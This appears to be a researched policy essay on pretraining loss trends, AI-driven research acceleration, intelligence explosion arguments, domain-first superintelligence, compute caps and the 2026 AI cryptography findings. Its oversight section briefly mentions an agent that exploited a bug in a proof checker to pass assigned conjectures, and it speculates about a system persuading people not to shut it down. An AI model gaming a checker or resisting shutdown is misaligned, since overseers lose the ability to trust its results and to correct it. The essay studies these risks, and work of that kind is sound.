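In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data is the main source of a modern model's intelligence, and that other methods mostly harness it. The usual formula for the loss, also called log-perplexity, is

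−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score zero.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on internal code that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, they suddenly began to solve one after another. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

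METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

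The size of the jump depends a lot on the period it is compared with. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR is comparing 2026 with a period in which OpenAI's pretraining had largely stalled. Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. According to the blog, this is doubtful, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

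*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, proposes an explanation in which AI has no special role. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. After fixing its problems, OpenAI could apply all those improvements at once and use the computing power it had accumulated. This would produce a sharp bend in the curve even if humans came up with every idea. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model behind the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has caught up, whereas an acceleration caused by AI should continue.

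In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to OpenAI with his own company's loss curve. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This strengthens the case for the specialised route, because an automated researcher would supply better methods. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories need it to find out which methods work, so even many highly capable automated researchers could spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

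### Who had the ideas?

A falling loss shows that methods improved or computing power increased, but not who thought of the methods. The most direct evidence of that is what researchers say. Huxiu reports that one OpenAI researcher credited a key insight behind GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and that another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts suggest that AI contributes to new methods as well as carrying out instructions, though in both cases a person took part in the conversation and had chosen the subject. A few memorable cases also don't show how often this happens.

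METR tried to measure AI's contribution at Anthropic, where it had access to confidential information. The capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

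Tadepalli puts AI's share of progress below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and the extra computers account for part of the progress. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Whether to credit AI with the remaining gain depends partly on how credit is counted, since the company might not have bought the computers without AI.

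A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page that its pseudonymous author keeps adding to, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents weren't good enough at the time, so nobody attributed the speedup to AI doing research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, which may have been because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

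Even if METR's guess is right, it is about the speed of research rather than who supplies the ideas. An AI could account for most of an acceleration by writing code and running experiments quickly, without coming up with any of the ideas itself. OpenAI's measurements have the same limitation. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second OpenAI report, covers agent use, lines of code changed and numbers of experiments, all of which could increase while people still supplied the ideas.

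### Can an AI learn a job it has never practised?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not quickly lead to general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI improving itself inside a datacentre to keep raising its test scores without becoming much better at what the tests are supposed to measure. For example, a superhuman AI researcher might have excellent ideas about training and still be unable to produce an AI that is a good diplomat.

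He first claims that AI gets better at the tasks it practises, rather than at everything together. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. Nobody would need to do this if skills transferred easily from one task to another.

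OpenAI's loss record is some evidence against him, because several abilities improved together as the models got better at predicting unseen code. But the abilities that stood out were mathematics and cybersecurity, where models can practise with automatic feedback, so we can't infer from the record what would happen in a field where they get no practice.

Reed next argues that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money or negotiating with an armed group, but few records of every step someone took. Programming is unusual because the text online is the work itself. For most other jobs, Reed says, training a language model is like trying to build AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a popular board game that Claude can write about persuasively but isn't great at playing.

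One reply is that better algorithms could learn from less data, as people do when they learn to drive in weeks. Reed answers that many tasks have no relevant data, so learning more efficiently wouldn't help. This seems too strong, because someone starting a first job as a negotiator has no record of previous negotiations to study but can apply general knowledge. How much of a job a system can learn from related work before it begins, and how fast it learns the rest, matters more than whether data on the job itself exists.

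Companies might also simulate the missing experience. Reed doubts that a system could tell whether it was learning the right things from its simulations. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. If graders are this unreliable in programming, they may be much worse at grading a simulated election campaign. He also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that some information exists only once people act. For example, a company can't look up how many customers will want a new product, because the customers haven't decided yet.

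Hayek's point applies much more to businesses and elections than to physics or medicine, where the facts don't depend on what anyone buys. It also applies to human experts. To be superhuman, an AI system only has to predict customers better than the best marketers do, and those marketers are often wrong.

Reed takes the objection from continual learning most seriously. An automated researcher would not need to teach its successor every job in advance if it could make the successor superb at learning new ones. Reed replies that nobody can develop such an ability without varied real problems to test it on, which evolution had. But people learned to run companies and design rockets, though neither was part of human evolution. Developers could similarly test a learning method on games, languages and sciences that they had kept out of its training. Success on many unfamiliar tasks would be fairly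 good evidence that the method could learn others, though weaker evidence for jobs in which feedback takes years.

Reed concludes that general superintelligence is possible but will require companies to put AI to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, perhaps taking over one industry at a time. If he is right, an AI that is superhuman at AI research would be another domain superintelligence rather than a shortcut to AGI, which supports the domain-first forecast. His argument is most convincing for a laboratory that keeps its AI to itself. But companies sell their models while they develop new ones, so they can learn from how the models are used while they do research.

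### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to come sooner than the last, which means research must speed up faster than the work grows. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If each further improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, development times shrink by a fifth each round, to 9.6 months and then 7.7. An unlimited number of generations would fit into 60 months, so progress would become explosive until it ran into some other limit. If each improvement instead takes 1.8 times as much work, development times grow to 14.4 months and then 17.3, even though research is still speeding up.

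Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks an explosion is not imminent. Smith summarises the four arguments of a guest post that Naam wrote for his blog in September:

- AI can automate only short pieces of research.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI's ability speeds it up less.
- Continued acceleration would therefore take exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress has not yet accelerated.

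Later evidence has weakened the last argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. OpenAI's loss record and METR's study of Anthropic suggest that progress sped up again later, at least at those companies. The argument about short tasks is still correct, but success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

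Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for an intelligence explosion. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects AI research to change as suddenly, since its results can also be checked, and notes that today's models already work at about ten times human speed. The comparison fits small experiments, which resemble checking a proof, better than it fits the largest training runs, which take three or four months by the outside estimates that gw cites. A laboratory that needed the result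 of one such run to plan the next could complete only three or four a year, however clever its researchers were.

Smith now doubts that people worried about AI safety should focus on this debate. He bets that today's AI could take control of the planet if it had enough autonomy, memory and robots. If he is right, AI could be extremely powerful without an intelligence explosion.

### What else might change first

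Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths to an intelligence explosion, which differ in how AI has changed the rest of the world by the time the explosion begins. On the "silent" path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough leads suddenly to superintelligence. On the second, AI speeds up the economy and most kinds of research, though people are still needed, and the explosion comes later. On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

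The specialised-researcher route most resembles the silent path, because a company could automate its own research before AI changed much outside the company. Forethought does not think the case for expecting this is robust. Technologies rarely advance in one large jump, and the group judged in December 2025 that existing systems were already close to being able to transform other things. AI has since settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics while people were still directing AI research, which supports that judgement.

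The economic path would also address part of Reed's objection. If hospitals, law firms and factories use AI for years before it takes over AI research, companies may by then have collected much of the practical experience he says they lack.

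## Would it be better to build domain superintelligence first?

The main argument for building domain superintelligence first is safety. A system that excels at one thing should be easier to control than one that excels at everything, and it could still bring many of the benefits. Supporters also hope that specialized systems will use less energy and reach more people. But superhuman skill in a single field, such as virology or code-breaking, can be dangerous by itself, and in late 2026 the US government and the leading AI companies had to deal with such a case.

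### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest dangers come from combining autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (a broad range of abilities) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A machine with all three at or above the level of top experts could replace people altogether, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could control it. He wants governments to prevent companies from building one until they can guarantee that it is safe.

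AI that lacks at least one of the properties can remain a tool, as in most of these examples:

| Example | Acts on its own in the world | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
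| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre's standard for "full AGI" is much higher than the usual one for AGI. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, reserves the term for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts. Aguirre would regulate general systems at the level of a typical person, but not forbid them, so AGI by the usual standard could come first under his plan. He wants to put off building a generalist that acts autonomously and is superhuman at nearly everything.

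Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by waiting. Some of the most useful AI systems are narrow and cheap to train. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Better tools like it could help biologists and doctors make a lot of progress. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real drawback. But people could still build AGI later, and if they rush, they may not be able to undo the result. He says almost everyone would still get the benefits eventually, though people who are dying now may not live to see them.

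General models settled most of the famous problems in the mathematics of 2026, which suggests that generality is more useful than the AlphaFold example implies. This doesn't refute Aguirre, since a general model that answers one mathematical question is close to an oracle. But it does mean that we may lose more by giving up generality than by giving up autonomy.

### How the limits would work

Aguirre's plan has four parts:

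1. Developers report how much computation they use to train and run any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations a second.
2. Governments cap the computation behind any model's output, starting at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 a second.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties face strict liability for the harm these cause.
4. A regulator issues licences in tiers. The lowest tier requires only a notification, while the highest requires numerical guarantees of safety before development begins.

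By Aguirre's rough conversion, the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 of the Nvidia chips common in 2025. A system running at that speed would use up the total allowance in 116 days.

Features built into the chips could help enforce the caps. Each chip would sign messages with a secret key, so a regulator could check the chip's location by timing its signed replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request must be within 300 kilometres. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a new permit, or to block connections to chips outside an approved group. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, which would make such rules easier to impose.

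The caps are mainly a barrier against general superintelligence, while liability is supposed to discourage full AGI. Suppose an AI agent empties thousands of bank accounts. Under ordinary law, the victims might have to prove that someone was careless, which is hard when nobody understands how the model works. Under strict liability, they would only have to prove that the agent caused the loss. They could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and those companies would then have to divide the cost among themselves. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. That would give companies a financial reason to prefer specialized systems.

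Better algorithms would gradually weaken the caps, as Aguirre acknowledges. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a model within the cap could do what would originally have taken nearly 100 times as much computation. The starting level Aguirre proposed in March 2025 was also higher than the computation used for any AI system that existed then. Governments could lower the cap, but a lower cap would affect more ordinary computing.

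### Energy, phones and access

The Princeton group's reasons are more practical. Belova and colleagues want small specialist models that run on phones and laptops instead of in data centres. They cite an estimate that a long query to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses about 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers, more than enough to charge a phone. A model with 8 billion parameters on a laptop uses less than 0.001 watt-hours to answer a short prompt, running at about 7 watts for 0.4 seconds.

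They warn that these workloads are too different to show how much energy a local model saves. The long query has 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, while the short prompt has 64 tokens. Energy use also depends on the servers and the model. The same long query takes about 7 watt-hours with DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's Azure service, and about 3 with GPT-4o. DeepSeek's long query uses about 37,000 times as much energy as the laptop's short prompt, but GPT-4o uses only about 20 times as much per token as the laptop. Even that comparison is rough, because the figures don't show whether the laptop model could have answered the long query.

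The saving also comes from using a small model, specialist or not, so specialising helps only if it makes a small model good enough to replace a large one. Cheaper AI may lead people to use more of it. If each query took 90% less energy but people made ten times as many, total consumption would not change. Belova and colleagues expect new uses to absorb much of the saving, and say that efficiency must be combined with deliberate limits or a price on carbon.

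The argument about access is stronger. A farmer in rural Kenya could get advice on maize without an internet connection, and a technician in an underground factory could look up a hydraulic fault. Neither would have to pay a subscription or send private data to a company. But they need a competent adviser more than a superhuman one, so the argument supports building small specialist models rather than domain superintelligence.

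Belova and colleagues propose choosing the model with the highest value of

*P* / (*E* + λ*C*),

where *P* is performance in the domain, *E* is energy use, *C* is cost and λ sets how much cost matters. This could favour a bad model if it is cheap enough. If the bottom of the fraction is 1 for a model that gets 60% of diagnoses right and 10 for one that gets 95% right, the worse model wins easily. The group says that a model should be good enough for its task, so the formula needs a minimum standard of performance.

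Putting expert models on everyone's devices also creates a security problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public. Users can remove the safeguards, train the model on dangerous material and use it where no company can monitor them. A supporter of specialist models can reply that one specialized in maize is harmless, and that developers could release it while withholding one specialized in viruses. Releasing a generalist would release both kinds of knowledge.

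### A few strategic domains

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) gives the basic objection to the domain-first recommendation, which is that AI can be dangerous without being general if it surpasses people "in a few strategic domains". Yampolskiy does not list the domains or explain how the harm would come about, but a person could provide the harmful goal and carry out the plan, so the machine would only have to provide the skill. For example, a program that designed deadly viruses on request would be a serious threat even though it was narrow and passive.

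Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think AGI is too vague to be a useful threshold for governments, since AI could threaten national security while still being unable to fold clothes. They advise governments to watch for three capabilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They include AI research because it could lead to rapid recursive improvement. A domain-first programme that included AI research might therefore produce the superhuman generalist it was meant to postpone.

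Companies already do some of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI based this decision on one capability and didn't have to settle whether Astra was AGI.

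Aguirre accepts much of the objection. He says an expert virology system should probably need a stricter licence even if it is narrow and passive. But he replies that people know how to govern the risks tools create, because the danger comes from whoever uses the tool, whereas an autonomous superhuman generalist might pursue aims of its own.

A dangerous tool is harder to govern when more people have it. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 63% with a million users and about 0.1% with 1,000. Narrow systems this dangerous may be manageable if few people can use them, but the Princeton group wants wide access.

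### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects online banking, private messages and military networks. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on some cryptographic methods, though these did not affect any systems in use. AI companies later disclosed more serious findings. In a statement on 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other government offices said that these findings affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

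The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted a small team, working closely with it, to do any further research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It is unclear whether all the laboratories that received such a request complied (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). On 8 December the agency disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

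In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They defended the research, arguing that early discoveries give defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

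VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials had a different worry, that China could steal the companies' work. Both concerns are reasonable, and how much each one matters changes as the research goes on. The first discoveries helped defenders by showing that important systems needed replacing. Once everyone knows that, further work on attacks may help a thief more than a defender, unless it shows which systems to replace first.

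The case supports Yampolskiy's claim. The danger came from skill in one field and did not depend on whether the models counted as AGI. A specialist code-breaker with the same skill would have caused as much alarm. The models also did not need to create anything, because the methods they attacked already existed and finding a weakness in one is a well-defined problem.

However, Claude Mythos Preview is a general model, so the July findings show how hard it is to confine a dangerous skill to specialised systems. A rule that covered only purpose-built code-breaking systems would not have applied to this model. The findings also affect Aguirre's plan, because his chip controls depend on cryptographic signatures. The controls would have to use newer standards, which the companies say the weaknesses do not affect.

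### Would a system that only solves be easier to oversee?

If a system solves problems but does not create its own, people decide what it works on. They can refuse to give it dangerous problems and can often check its answers before using them. A system that chose its own problems could spend months on one its overseers had not thought to forbid.

Checking is not always simple, though. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify some AI results by running a program. Subtler results may need experts even when there is a formal proof, because someone has to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means. Overseeing a solver therefore still takes skilled people, who may have to examine far more results than before.

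A solver can also reach a harmless goal by harmful means. The agent that exploited a bug in the proof checker at the simulated mathematics conference was only assigned conjectures to prove. By contrast, a very original system that could only write essays might do little damage. Whether a system can act without approval probably matters more for oversight than whether it can create. A solver would be safer mainly because its users would have less reason to let it run unsupervised.

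Superhuman solving could make later systems safer. Aguirre hopes that developers will prove mathematically that an AI system has certain properties, such as always letting people shut it down. In 2025 this was possible only for short programs and simple properties. Since then, AI has helped to write formal proofs millions of lines long. If that skill carries over to software, it is a good argument for developing AI that is superhuman at mathematics before developing superhuman generalists. The hard part would be stating the right property, because a proof that a shutdown switch works does not show that the system won't persuade people not to use it.

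### Could developers keep to the order?

Even if it would be better to build domain superintelligence first, companies may not do so. General models appeal to more customers and often outperform specialists, so a company that was alone in giving them up would lose business to rivals. Aguirre also concedes that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous.

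A society of specialists would also become more general with each new member. Belova and colleagues argue that it would still be easier to inspect than one large model, and they want people to approve irreversible actions such as giving a drug. But they also look forward to AI scientists that run whole research cycles without human intervention. A broad society of superhuman specialists that worked this way would have all three of the properties that worry Aguirre.

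Countries face the same competitive pressure as companies. Aguirre thinks China and the United States would each have to decide that superintelligence was against their own interests, then use the chip controls to check on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on threats. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state that tried to gain dominance through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It might discourage an open race to superintelligence, but it is poorly suited to making countries build domain superintelligence first. From outside, a data centre training a specialist medical AI may look much like one training a general AI, and a mistake could start a war.

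A more realistic version of the recommendation would let companies keep their general models. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power might use half of it for general training and half for a few skills. This could produce a system that is superhuman in a few fields and close to human level elsewhere. Leading models already look somewhat like this, so developers could keep their current methods. They would have to choose which abilities to push beyond human level and hold back the dangerous ones.

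Some evidence suggests that governments can make companies hold back. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. But this happens in secret, so outsiders can't tell what standards officials apply or whether a company could ignore them.
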